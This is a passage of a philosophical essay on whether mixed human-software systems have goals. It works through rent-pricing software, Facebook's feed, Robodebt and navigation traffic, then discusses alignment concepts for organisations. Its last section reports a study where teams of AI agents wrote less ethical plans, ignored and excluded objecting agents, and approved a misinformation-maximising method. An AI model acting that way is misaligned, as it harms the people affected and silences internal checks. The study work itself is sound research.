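A preference for rational interpretations could hide an organisation's failures. Suppose that one of Uber's sensors signals rain and nobody notices. Brouwer and colleagues think it more natural to say that Uber had the evidence and failed to act on it. But Uber would look more rational if the interpreter decided that it never had the evidence. They could reply that the sensor's signals count as Uber's evidence on other days, and that an interpretation that leaves them out whenever they would make Uber look irrational is needlessly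 complicated. That seems right, but the verdict then depends on how much weight the interpreter gives to simplicity. They concede that it is hard to show how to compare interpretations across different structures without making their theory more formal. What counts as the company's evidence is therefore another choice for an investigator to make before she sees the results.

### Social and electronic hardware

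List also suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with social instead of electronic hardware. Organised groups and AI systems both tend to combine information from several sources, and both need to keep their judgements consistent and revise them when new evidence arrives. If a system made up of people or computers can be an agent, there is no obvious reason why a mixture of the two couldn't be one, and List expects technology to blur the boundary between group agents and AI systems.

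This parallel better supports the idea that software can be part of a group's procedure than the idea that it can be a member. A processor helps an AI system form judgements without having any of its own. List also says that some weaker AI systems are best seen as advanced tools.

He also points out that people make up a group agent, whereas the designers of an AI system usually create it without being part of it. If the software on the rent committee had attitudes, they would not automatically be its designers' attitudes, just as an adult's beliefs are not automatically her parents' beliefs.

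*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) sets out a stricter test that could help to identify members of a group agent. Under this test, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through its own beliefs and goals. For the last condition, List asks whether a belief or goal makes a difference to the action. If the software votes for higher rents because it represents competitors' buildings as full, changing that representation should change the vote, but rewording the question should not.

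On List's account, software that runs deterministic code can still have alternatives. The exact state of its circuits may allow only one result, but the description "the software that thinks competitors are full" fits many circuit states, and these may lead to different votes. List holds that the possibilities that matter for choice are the ones at this coarser level of description, for people as well as for machines.

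List excludes thermostats and simple chess computers because we can explain them at least as well without supposing that they choose. His test is stricter than Dennett's, which a thermostat just passes, and the advert counter would fail List's test. A language model that Ana and Ben consult only at meetings might pass, since List thinks a system that acts only when prompted is like a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the time. He also thinks that corporations can satisfy all three conditions. So both the committee and one of its software members could in principle make choices.

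### Does a member have to know that it belongs?

Some philosophers would deny that software can act together with people. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) reviews several of their theories and objects that such theories exclude AI by requiring shared consciousness. Tuomela and Miller require each participant to intend the joint action and to believe that the others do too. John Searle thinks that people who act together have a basic, biological sense of doing something together. Michael Bratman requires intentions that fit together, along with beliefs about one another's intentions. The objection describes Searle's view fairly, but Bratman's conditions, as the article summarises them, involve only intentions and beliefs, which List would allow in a system without experiences.

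Strasser and Wilby argue in *The AI-Stance* that the more demanding theories exclude too much. Young children and some animals seem to act jointly with others, although they lack an adult's web of connected beliefs. Strasser and Wilby propose a category of *minimal* joint action, between using a tool and working with a full partner. They argue that it makes sense to ascribe beliefs and goals to an artificial system only within the domain it was designed for. This fits pricing software better than a general-purpose language model, whose domain has much less clear limits.

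A group agent doesn't need all its members to be committed to a joint project. Strasser and Wilby follow Bratman in saying that two cooks making hollandaise sauce are not truly collaborating if one is doing it at gunpoint. But Pettit counts unwilling workers as members of a company, provided they foresee that their work contributes to what the company does. So software wouldn't be excluded for lacking enthusiasm. The advert counter would still fail Pettit's condition because it represents nothing about the committee. A language model that had read the committee's rules and minutes might represent the effect of its vote, whether or not it experienced anything.

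Pettit's argument for this condition is specifically about people. He says we regard what a person does for a group as something she could in principle answer for, not as a reflex. He also defines group agency as something human beings exercise together, so a mixed committee would require a wider definition. But he accepts that a beehive can be an agent too, and his reasons seem compatible with a group in which people knowingly play their parts and some software members contribute more like bees.

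Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?*, conclude that AI can be a team member because people and AI can contribute different strengths. They do so after considering the objection that teams need shared understanding and that AI lacks consciousness, intentions and an inherent grasp of goals. They mention research in which people who brainstormed with digital agents began to leave the work to them. This shows that software can change how a team behaves, but a tool could do that too, much as a calculator may lead its owner to stop doing mental arithmetic.

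*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* has a similar difficulty. It proposes that people and AI form a collective agent if they have aligned goals, complementary abilities and stable interaction. Critics of such criteria warn of "cognitive bloat", in which every useful instrument counts as part of somebody's mind. The article responds by separating contributions that make up a group's thinking from those that only assist it. One practical way to make this distinction is for the observer to change the software's estimate while keeping Ana's and Ben's judgements fixed.

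### What people treat as an agent

Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is a status people give one another in particular settings, rather than a property an individual has more or less of. They therefore reject the search for agency inside the software. In Samoan, for example, the grammar of a sentence can offer clues about whether the speaker sees somebody as an agent. On their view, we should ask when Ana and Ben at the letting firm begin to treat the software as a colleague who can answer for its votes.

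Timaite and Castelle are right that whether an algorithm is part of a group agent depends partly on things outside the software. The same program can be a tool in one office and part of the procedure in another, depending on each office's rules for using its output. Brouwer and colleagues make a compatible point about Uber's dispatch software. How it works depends on its algorithm, but it can send instructions to drivers only because Uber has made it the dispatcher.

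But what Ana and Ben call the software doesn't determine whether it finds better evidence when the adverts move. How people treat software can also be a poor guide to its role. Staff might chat with a language model as if it were a colleague but never act on what it writes, and hardly notice the advert counter that sets their rents.

Timaite and Castelle also warn that companies have a reason to persuade the public that their models are agents, because doing so can shift blame away from the companies and their developers. A regulator should therefore test what the software does in the organisation before accepting the company's description of it as a tool or a member.

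### Why a goal does not settle blame

The tests may show that a mixed group has a goal without showing whether the group can be blamed for pursuing it. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that robots could never be morally responsible, even if they had all the abilities of a moral agent, because their history as products of engineering deprives them of the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires. They also argue that collectives of people and robots cannot be morally responsible. Tests of present behaviour could not settle this dispute, because two systems with different histories might pursue the same goal and adapt equally well.

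Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, is more willing to blame mixed groups. On this account, a group can understand moral matters through its human members, much as Boeing builds planes through its employees. But the group is culpable for an act only if it could apply that understanding to the act, which requires people to play an appropriate part in bringing the act about.

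Suppose the letting firm raises the rent of a tenant who has just lost her job. In one version, Ana and Ben review her case and approve the rise. In another, the software raises her rent overnight and nobody sees the case. The firm has the same goal and charges the same rent in both versions, but on Storrs-Fox's account it may be culpable only when Ana and Ben reviewed the case.

This could reward a firm for removing people from its decisions. Storrs-Fox therefore wants regulators and company leaders to ensure that people have the right roles in mixed groups. List's work suggests a further safeguard, since he holds that individuals can be responsible for designing or authorising a system as well as for operating it. Whoever arranged for rents to rise overnight without review might be to blame for doing so.

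It may not be possible to blame the human members as a separate group instead. Storrs-Fox points out that the left-handed employees of a company probably don't form a group agent, because they have no goals or coordinated actions apart from the company's. Replacing all the right-handed employees with AI wouldn't change that. If Ana and Ben had no way of agreeing on rents without the software, they probably wouldn't form a group agent either, and a regulator would have no human committee to hold responsible.

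## The tests applied to four real systems

We can apply the same tests to four real systems: the many competing US landlords who set their rents with software from one company, RealPage; Facebook's news feed; an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments; and road traffic that follows navigation apps. The landlords resemble the letting firm on a much larger scale, and since 2022 renters and prosecutors have argued in court that they use the software to raise rents together.

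### Rent-setting software shared by competitors

The most detailed account of the software is the US government's amended complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (Department of Justice, 2025). It contains allegations, not findings. According to the complaint, landlords who use RealPage's main pricing programs send it their signed rents, renewals and future vacancies every night. Each morning the software recommends a rent for every floor plan in a building. The property manager can accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter her own. She can accept many recommendations at once, but she has to justify every refusal, and a RealPage pricing adviser who disagrees can take the matter to her boss. Landlords can also switch on a setting that accepts changes automatically, by default up to 3% a day and 8% a week.

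RealPage and the federal government proposed a settlement in November 2025. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) involves no trial and no admission of wrongdoing. ProPublica reported that RealPage would stop offering software that uses competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. Under the terms the Department of Justice (2025) announced, RealPage would also redesign features that limited price cuts, and a court-appointed monitor would check its compliance.

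Other cases have lasted longer. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026) records that LivCor, one of the landlords, settled with nine states in June 2026. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states has asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal ends their claims. In the District of Columbia, a judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for a jury trial, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

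Renters have come closest to a final result. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The settlements are poor evidence of what anyone was pursuing, because a defendant may pay to avoid the cost of a trial.

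#### One landlord or all of them

An analyst who wants to know whether a landlord pursues its own profit could draw the boundary around that landlord, its staff and its use of the software. If she wants to know whether the landlords together behave like one very large landlord, she could draw it around RealPage and all the landlords who use its software. With either boundary, a fair adaptation window would be at least a year, because a standard lease lasts twelve months and RealPage generally retrained its newest program three or four times a year.

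Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tested which of these goals better predicts rents. They collected rents and occupancy rates from 2005 to 2019 for apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas, and used archived surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies had adopted pricing software and when. For ten of these areas, they also estimated that demand for a typical building would fall by about 3.3% if it alone raised its rent by 1%, but by only about 1.3% if all the buildings in the data did the same. Landlords who maximised their joint profit would therefore charge more than landlords who each maximised their own.

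Each goal implies a different profit margin, and subtracting that margin from the rent gives an estimate of the landlord's costs. If the assumed goal is correct, the unexplained part of those costs should be unrelated to the number of similar competing buildings nearby. By this standard, joint profit fitted better than separate profit from 2009 to 2017, both for users of RealPage's program YieldStar and for users of LRO, then a rival program. The test statistics were 2.93 and 2.67, where anything above 1.96 is significant. The tests found no significant evidence that users of one program took account of the profits of users of the other.

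This test is harder than a comparison with chance, because the alternative is also a sensible goal. But the result could be an accident. Calder-Wang and Kim, who had no access to the software, point out that a program would also set high rents if it ignored how competitors react or underestimated how many renters leave when rents rise. The rents would then look as if they served all the landlords, when they resulted from a mistake made for each landlord separately.

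#### What happened when the market changed

Landlords with the software adapted to the market faster than landlords without it. In the recession of 2008 to 2010 they lowered rents more and filled more flats, and in the recovery they raised rents more and accepted more vacancies. This is good evidence that the individual landlord, together with its software, tries to fit rents to demand. We can infer little from it about the larger group, because landlords pursuing joint profit would also respond to a recession.

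To tell the goals apart, we need a change in which other landlords use the software. A landlord that cares only about its own profit has no reason to charge more because its competitor uses the same software. Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords using each program charged more, and had more empty flats, in neighbourhoods where more of their competitors used the same program. The share of competitors using the other program made no significant difference. This pattern fits a goal of joint profit, although costs may have been higher in the neighbourhoods where the software was popular.

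RealPage's purchase of LRO in December 2017 provided another test. A group that maximised the joint profit of RealPage's customers should then have started to count the profits of both sets of landlords. Rents and occupancy did not change significantly in the places where the merger mattered most. The test of joint profit against separate profit was also inconclusive for 2018 and 2019, with a statistic of 1.48. But RealPage kept the two programs and their databases apart during those years, so the software had no means of responding to the merger.

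The complaint describes features that would make the software slower to cut rents than to raise them. The program recommends the rent it calculates to be best today if that would bring in more revenue than yesterday's, but if it would bring in less, a feature called the "governor" recommends the recent average instead. The program also never recommends a rent below a minimum calculated from competitors' rents. These features seem to conflict with the finding that users cut their rents faster in a recession, but that recession ended a decade before RealPage launched its newest program in 2020. Nobody has published an equally careful study of what the newer software did in a downturn.

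New York's ban on algorithmic rent-setting could show what happens to rents without the software. Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025) dates the ban to 15 December 2025. The federal settlement would be a less tidy experiment, because a comparison of rents before and after the settlement date would start too late. MassLandlords' *RealPage, Greystar, Other Landlords Agree to Settlement in DOJ Antitrust Lawsuit* reports RealPage's statement that it had changed its formulas months earlier.

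#### Who decides the rent

According to the complaint, managers accepted an average of 40% to 50% of the recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023, counting a rent as accepted if it was within 1% of the recommendation. Nearly 60% of rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. Calder-Wang and Kim cite press reports of 80% to 90% acceptance, which may use a looser definition.

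None of these figures shows who decides. An article by economists at PYMNTS puts the best published estimate of the software's effect at about 1.5% of rent, so a manager could stay within 5% of every recommendation and still cancel that effect completely. But if the landlord uses a popular setting, the software changes the price of each flat afterwards, even if the manager refused every recommendation, based on how many of the competitors' flats will soon be empty. The software is part of the landlord's procedure for that adjustment, though it may be only a tool for the main recommendation.

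The evidence that the landlords form one agent is weak. Businesses that fix prices together also maximise joint profit, yet each remains a separate agent that might cheat. The complaint quotes a RealPage executive who expected landlords with the software to "likely move in unison versus against each other", which fits several coordinating agents at least as well as it fits one. It also describes a landlord who objected in May 2022 that the program kept recommending rent increases although the building was heading for too few leases, which a mere part of a larger agent would have had no reason to do.

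A settlement with another landlord, Cortland, suggests a better test. It requires Cortland to stop using outside pricing software or use it only under a monitor. If Cortland left the system and its rents stayed the same, a single agent that used to count Cortland's profits as its own would start to undercut Cortland. Landlords that had always pursued their own profits would have no new reason to undercut it.

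RealPage and each large landlord have the offices and procedures of a group agent. RealPage's customers as a group have far fewer of these. They attend user meetings, and the complaint describes competitors exchanging plans by email and telephone, but nobody can speak for all of them or settle a conflict between two of their decisions.

RealPage earns money from selling software, and in a 2019 planning document it set a target of $10 million in additional contracts. Some economists argue that a supplier in this position should recommend competitive rents, because landlords would hesitate to buy software that loses them tenants. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that coordinated rents might help RealPage keep its existing customers. Either way, we can't infer the landlords' goal in using the software from RealPage's goal of selling it.

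#### What it did to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint profit maximisation added about $25 a month to the rent of each flat in 2019. Across 4.2 million flats, that comes to about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion. The slides by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) give a figure of $53 a month, based on the assumption that RealPage had fully combined its two groups of customers after the merger.

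Government economists produced a larger estimate of $70 a month for each flat, or $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. But the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) explains that the analysis isolates the effect of coordination and does not measure the overall effect on rents, so it leaves out any benefit from rents that follow the market more closely. RealPage maintains that its use of data lowered rents and vacancies.

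According to the article at PYMNTS, the effect might be small because landlords weren't taking many tenants from each other to begin with. When most buildings are nearly full, a landlord has few empty flats for tenants who leave a more expensive competitor. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate rents that landlords could reach just by sharing information from rents they could keep up only by punishing anyone who charges less. Estimates from that method would bear directly on whether the landlords pursue anything together.

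### Facebook's feed after 2018

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's news feed would favour posts that led people to interact with friends and family, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The Wall Street Journal described the new target in 2021, using documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. A like was worth one point, a reshare five, and a long comment thirty. The software ranked posts partly by their predicted point totals.

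Suppose that one post would get 1,000 likes and nothing else, and another would get 100 likes, 20 reshares and 40 long comments. The first earns 1,000 points. The second earns 100 + 100 + 1,200 = 1,400, so it ranks higher in the feed despite getting far fewer likes. We can therefore predict much of what the ranking software does from the written target. This is close to true by definition, since engineers built the software to pursue that target, and it doesn't show why the company wanted the points.

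People outside the company adapted quickly. According to the Journal, an internal report described a Polish political party that had increased the share of its posts that were negative from about half to 80% because of the new ranking. The party wanted attention or votes, and nobody at Facebook had asked it to attack its opponents more often. An analyst who included the parties and publishers in the system would see that the feed had become angrier after the change, and might conclude that the system was pursuing anger.

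The company's response to proposed fixes is better evidence. Facebook's own researchers suggested that the software should stop boosting posts just because long chains of strangers would probably reshare them. The Journal reported that Zuckerberg allowed this for some political and health content but opposed extending it if it materially reduced interactions. But The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had cut the weight of the "angry" reaction, which once counted five times as much as a like, to zero in September 2020. People then saw less misinformation and were as active as before.

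So the company seems to have accepted a remedy that didn't reduce activity and resisted one that did. A system that pursued anger would have resisted both. Anger looks more like a side effect that the company tolerated when removing it would have reduced activity. But two decisions from a leaked collection of documents are a small sample, and other considerations may have influenced each.

Interactions may have been a means to another goal. Facebook accepted a fall in viewing time, announcing early in 2018 that its changes had already cut it by about 50 million hours a day. This is evidence against viewing time being the company's final goal in the short run. But the documents also show that staff were worried because people were posting and commenting less, and feared that users might eventually leave. On that reading, the company gave up some viewing time to keep its users and the advertising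 revenue they brought in. To tell whether interactions were a goal in themselves, we would have to see what Facebook did in a year when more interactions meant less revenue.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms than users with the ordinary feed, so the ranking does help to keep people there. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not change detectably. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had taken emergency measures against misinformation during part of the study, so the ordinary feed may have contained less of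 it than usual.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. The ranked feed contained more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. This is evidence that such a feed pursues something other than what its users say they want. But the evidence comes from Twitter rather than Facebook, and amplification alone is no better than the rising anger on Facebook at distinguishing a goal from a side effect.

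Facebook's staff and ranking software can reasonably count as one system with a goal, because people with authority over the software kept adjusting it in response to its results. The company also has the procedures of a group agent. However, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and personally decided some of the questions above. For the choice between remedies and interactions, "the company's goal" may mean little more than its controlling owner's goal, even though Facebook is far from being one person with helpers. To tell the two goals apart, we would need a case in which he was absent or overruled.

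If the system includes the parties and publishers, it clearly contains several agents. They respond to the same ranking for their own purposes, and they would oppose a change that helped Facebook at their expense.

### Australia's automated welfare debts

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used automated data-matching to demand repayments from people who had received welfare benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported on it in July 2023.

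Benefits depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight, but the tax office usually held only a yearly total, which the scheme divided by 26. For example, a man might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose his job and correctly report no income for the other half. His yearly income would be A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program would treat him as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight he was out of work. If he couldn't produce old payslips to correct this, he would receive a demand for money he didn't owe.

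The scheme's official purpose, recovering overpayments, predicts its behaviour badly. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady wages, and many people on benefits have irregular ones. An office trying to find true debts would have checked the cases of those with irregular wages first. The government had promised savings in its budgets, and the goal of recording those savings predicts the scheme's behaviour much better. It explains why the government sent so many demands, left the recipients to find the evidence, and counted on money from debts that nobody had verified.

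We can use the Commission's report to test whether the scheme changed course when people learned that it was wrong. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way was not consistent with the law. In early 2017, after many complaints in the press, the government improved its letters and made it easier to get help, but kept averaging. That year, members of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions set aside debts based on averages. The government did not appeal, although an appeal could have produced a ruling that applied to everyone. In 2018, an outside law firm also gave the department unfavourable draft advice, which the department never had finalised.

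The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. In 2020 it announced refunds of about A$721 million to some 373,000 people.

For more than four years, then, the scheme failed the adaptation test for the goal of accurate debts. Like the thermostat, the program itself could not have adapted, but ministers and officials could have changed it at any time. They did not, partly because bad news did not reach everyone who could have acted on it. The 2015 proposal to the Cabinet did not mention that the scheme needed new legislation, and some ministers may never have seen the legal advice. Such a lack of information would normally excuse a failure to adapt, but here the system itself produced it, because officials who knew the advice chose not to pass it on.

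The same organisation responded when the consequences changed in other ways. It rewrote its letters within months of bad publicity, and it stopped using averages when it faced the prospect of a binding judgment. This pattern suggests that the government was trying to save money and avoid embarrassment, but not that anyone was pursuing false debts for their own sake.

The scheme cost more than it saved once the government had repaid the money and paid for shutting it down. Savings could still have been the goal. But a single agent pursuing savings over ten years with all the available information would probably have stopped in 2017, because the tribunal's decisions made large refunds much more likely.

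A model with several agents fits better. Ministers wanted savings to announce, officials in one department had promised to deliver them, and lawyers and officials in another department had reasons not to press an unwelcome objection. Each could act sensibly from their own point of view while the scheme kept producing a result that was bad for the government as a whole. The evidence comes from testimony and emails, which people may have shaped to protect themselves. Nobody ran a comparison that would settle it, such as rewarding one team of officials for calculating debts accurately and another for the amount recovered.

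The Australian government has the features of a group agent, with a Cabinet, authorised spokespeople and courts that can hold it to its own laws. In this case, it lacked a working repair procedure. Its lawyers' view that the scheme was unlawful, its tribunal's decisions and its policy of averaging contradicted one another, and for years nobody with the authority to settle the conflict did so. It would be a mistake to attribute attitudes to the scheme in addition to those of the government that ran it.

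### Traffic that follows navigation apps

Navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze show each driver a fast route under current conditions, and drivers who follow these routes can change how traffic spreads across a city. In January 2018, Leonia, a small New Jersey town near a busy bridge to New York, closed about 60 streets to outside drivers at rush hour because apps kept sending them through. People say that traffic "finds" a way through or "wants" to avoid a jam.

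An invented example shows why a common goal is unlikely. Every morning, 1,000 drivers commute to the same place. The motorway always takes 20 minutes. A side road takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The app recommends the side road as long as it is faster, so all 1,000 drivers end up there and take 20 minutes. If half of them used the motorway instead, they would still take 20 minutes, but the others would take 15, and the average would be 17.5.

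A single agent that wanted to keep average travel time low would send 500 drivers each way. Drivers who each tossed a coin would come very close to this split. The traffic in this example therefore does worse than chance at this goal, although every driver wants a short trip and every recommendation is meant to provide one.

Real cities are less extreme. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González (2016) used mobile phone data from five cities to compare drivers who each take their own fastest route with drivers who take the routes that are best for drivers as a whole. The second arrangement would have cut the time lost to congestion by up to 30%. So drivers who each take their own fastest route cause a good deal of avoidable delay, but traffic still moves far better than it would if they picked routes at random.

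Traffic passes a simple version of the adaptation test. When an accident blocks a road, the flow shifts to other roads within minutes. But each driver adapting separately would produce the same shift. A toll can help show whether traffic is behaving like a single agent or like many separate drivers. Suppose the town charges for the side road, and drivers mind the charge as much as an extra five minutes. With 500 drivers on it, the side road now feels as slow as the motorway, so the other 500 switch to the motorway. A single agent that only wanted short travel times wouldn't respond to the toll, because the toll doesn't make either road slower.

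A 1956 result by the economists Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten complicates this. Drivers who each take their fastest route settle into the same pattern that somebody would choose to minimise a particular sum. The sum is the total time the cars would take if they joined each road one at a time and each travelled with only the earlier cars present. In the example, the sum is lowest when all 1,000 drivers take the side road, which is what they do. Adding the toll to the sum also correctly predicts how drivers respond to the toll.

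One could therefore model the traffic as a single agent that pursues this sum, and the model would correctly predict the effects of many interventions. It would be odd to call the sum a goal, though. It depends on how long trips would have taken with fewer cars on the road, so it isn't an outcome that the traffic ever brings about. An analyst also has to build the formula from the drivers' separate choices. Correct predictions from a single-agent model therefore aren't always enough to show that a system has a goal.

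Traffic has no organisation either. Drivers don't agree on anything, and nobody can speak for them or correct them. The companies behind the apps do have goals, and they can influence many drivers at once. In 2021, for instance, Google began defaulting to routes that use less fuel when travel times are similar. If one company guided nearly everyone and chose routes to reduce total delay, the drivers and the company together might pass the tests that traffic now fails. To find out how close any city is to this, we would need to know what share of drivers follow the recommendations and how the apps choose routes, but the companies publish little about either.

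### The verdicts side by side

The table treats different boundaries as different systems.

| System and proposed goal | Does the goal predict? | Does the system adapt? | One agent? | Own attitudes? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One landlord with RealPage's software: its own profit | Partly; joint profit fitted better before 2018 | Yes, in recession and recovery | Probably | Yes, for large companies | Has a goal |
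| RealPage and all its users: their joint profit | Yes before 2018, unclear after | Suggestive; the merger was uninformative | Probably several | No | Coordination possible, common agent unproven |
| Facebook's staff and ranking software: interactions, as a means to keeping users | Yes | Yes | Probably, though its owner's goal is hard to separate | Yes | Has a goal |
| Facebook's feed with parties and publishers: anger | Poorly | Members adapt separately | Several | No | Side effect |
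| Robodebt and the officials behind it: accurate debts | Poorly | No, for over four years | Several | Only the government | Official purpose, not the working goal |
| Robodebt and the officials behind it: recorded savings | Yes | Partly, and late | Probably several | Only the government | Goal of ministers and some officials |
| Traffic with navigation apps: low total travel time | Partly; badly in the example | Drivers adapt separately | Several | No | No common goal |

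## Which alignment concepts carry over to mixed systems

AI alignment researchers try to get AI systems to pursue what people want. They developed most of their concepts for a single AI system whose designers are outside it. People now apply the same concepts to organisations, for example when they call a bank misaligned or complain that a ministry resists correction. But a mixed system may have one goal, several competing goals or none, so a concept that fits one mixed system may make no sense for another.

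| Concept | Meaning for an AI system | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with intentions | The system pursues what its principal (the person it acts for) wants | A principal with definite wishes, outside the system |
| Misspecified objective | The system does well on a target that omits part of what people want | A target, and something that responds to it |
| Wrongly generalised goal | The system learns a goal that fits its training but not what its trainers meant | A period of learning, and competence in new situations |
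| Instrumental drives | The system seeks survival and resources because they help with almost any goal | A lasting goal, and enough foresight to see what serves it |
| Corrigibility | The system lets people correct it or switch it off | Somebody outside who can correct it |

### Corporations as artificial agents

The case for applying such concepts to organisations predates today's language models. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argued that corporations are artificial intelligent agents that people already live alongside. A corporation has goals and makes plans. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its employees. Kuipers relies on a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. A thermostat also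 meets this definition, so the definition alone doesn't establish much.

Kuipers's best example is Apple, which fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He points out that this couldn't have happened if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. The example shows that Apple wasn't Jobs, but Apple might still have been a coalition of managers who outvoted him. Kuipers accepts that one can describe the firing as office politics, which he compares to neurons in a brain exciting and inhibiting one another until one signal dominates. To tell whether Apple acted as an agent in its own right or as a coalition of managers, we would need a case in which the managers' own interests conflicted with the company's.

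Corporations also differ from AI systems and people. They can merge, split and own one another, and they have no natural lifespan. Kuipers thought corporations had to get their imagination from their human members, because AI was far less imaginative than people. That gap has shrunk. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists mathematical results that AI systems have since produced, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

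Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. By that standard, no existing company is superintelligent, so experience with companies may be a poor guide to whether their usual checks, such as slow committees and employees who talk to journalists, would restrain a more capable system.

### Whose intentions count

The letting firm's pricing software has a fairly clear principal, because head office sets its target and is separate from the software. The principal of the firm as a whole might be its owners, head office, staff or tenants, and several of these are also parts of the firm.

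Company law partly answers the question of whom a company should be aligned with. In *Dodge v. Ford*, one of the American cases Kuipers reviews, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 1919 that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. In 2010, a Delaware court found that the directors of the classified-ads site Craigslist had breached their duty to a shareholder, eBay, by protecting the company's culture at the expense of shareholder value. But several legal scholars argue that a board may also consider employees, customers and the community if it can justify this by the shareholders' long-term interests. Once a sale of the company becomes inevitable, the board has to get the highest price. The answer to "aligned with whom?" can therefore change in a day, even if the company's staff, software and prices stay the same.

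It is more useful to draw the system's boundary so that the principal is outside it. If head office is part of the system, asking whether the system does what head office intends comes close to asking whether head office agrees with itself. We can ask whether the software and the manager pursue what head office wants, and then whether the firm, including head office, pursues what its owners want or what its tenants ought to get, and the answers may differ.

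We can't treat every principal as outside the system. Citizens vote, pay taxes and staff the offices of the state that is supposed to serve them. They may also have no single intention to align with. A majority of the rent committee accepted each of the two premises for a rise, but a majority also rejected the rise, so no decision could have matched all three majority views. For such groups, "doing what they intend" has to mean something like following a procedure they accept for settling their differences.

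Alignment can also be defined without reference to intentions or goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for how well a system, whether an AI or an economy, satisfies what humans want. A person in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because of farmers, lorry drivers and baristas who mostly work for their own reasons. On this definition, the coffee trade is fairly well aligned with that person even if it has no goal.

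The definition is convenient for systems like road traffic, but it doesn't distinguish a system that satisfies people because it is trying to from one that does so by accident. If conditions change, the first will probably look for another way to satisfy them, but the second will not. Kulveit and colleagues also note that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, so a platform could become better aligned in this sense by changing its users' tastes. When a system can influence people this strongly, we also need to know how they came to want what it gives them.

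### Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

If head office aligns the manager and the software separately, the firm as a whole may still not be aligned. As the example of the two message formats showed, members who want exactly the same thing can still settle on the worse outcome. Experiments with teams of AI agents provide further reasons for doubt.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single AI agents with teams running on the same model, on the same twelve tasks. In ten tasks, based on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies, the AI had to write a business proposal, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits. In the other two, it had to write software. One program recommended news articles, and the false articles attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care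 patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse at following the published principles on which Anthropic trains its models. People rated 74 of the proposals for ethics without knowing which came from teams. The teams averaged 0.38 out of 1 and the single agents 0.72. Single agents also refused more tasks, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap that an automated grader found.

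The transcripts suggest how this happened. A managing agent split each job into narrow tasks, and the agents who only searched the web or projected revenues didn't consider the ethics of the plan. Some agents with broader roles objected, but their colleagues ignored them and then left them off later emails. In one of the news runs, an agent proposed a method that would maximise misinformation, and a second agent approved it despite having built a more balanced one itself.

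The effect depends heavily on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed for the proposals and the sepsis program but stayed the same for the news program. The GPT models in the study mostly showed no gap, although GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team. The result also depends on whose intentions count, because the clients had asked for profit and the Opus 4.1 teams served that aim better than the single agents did.

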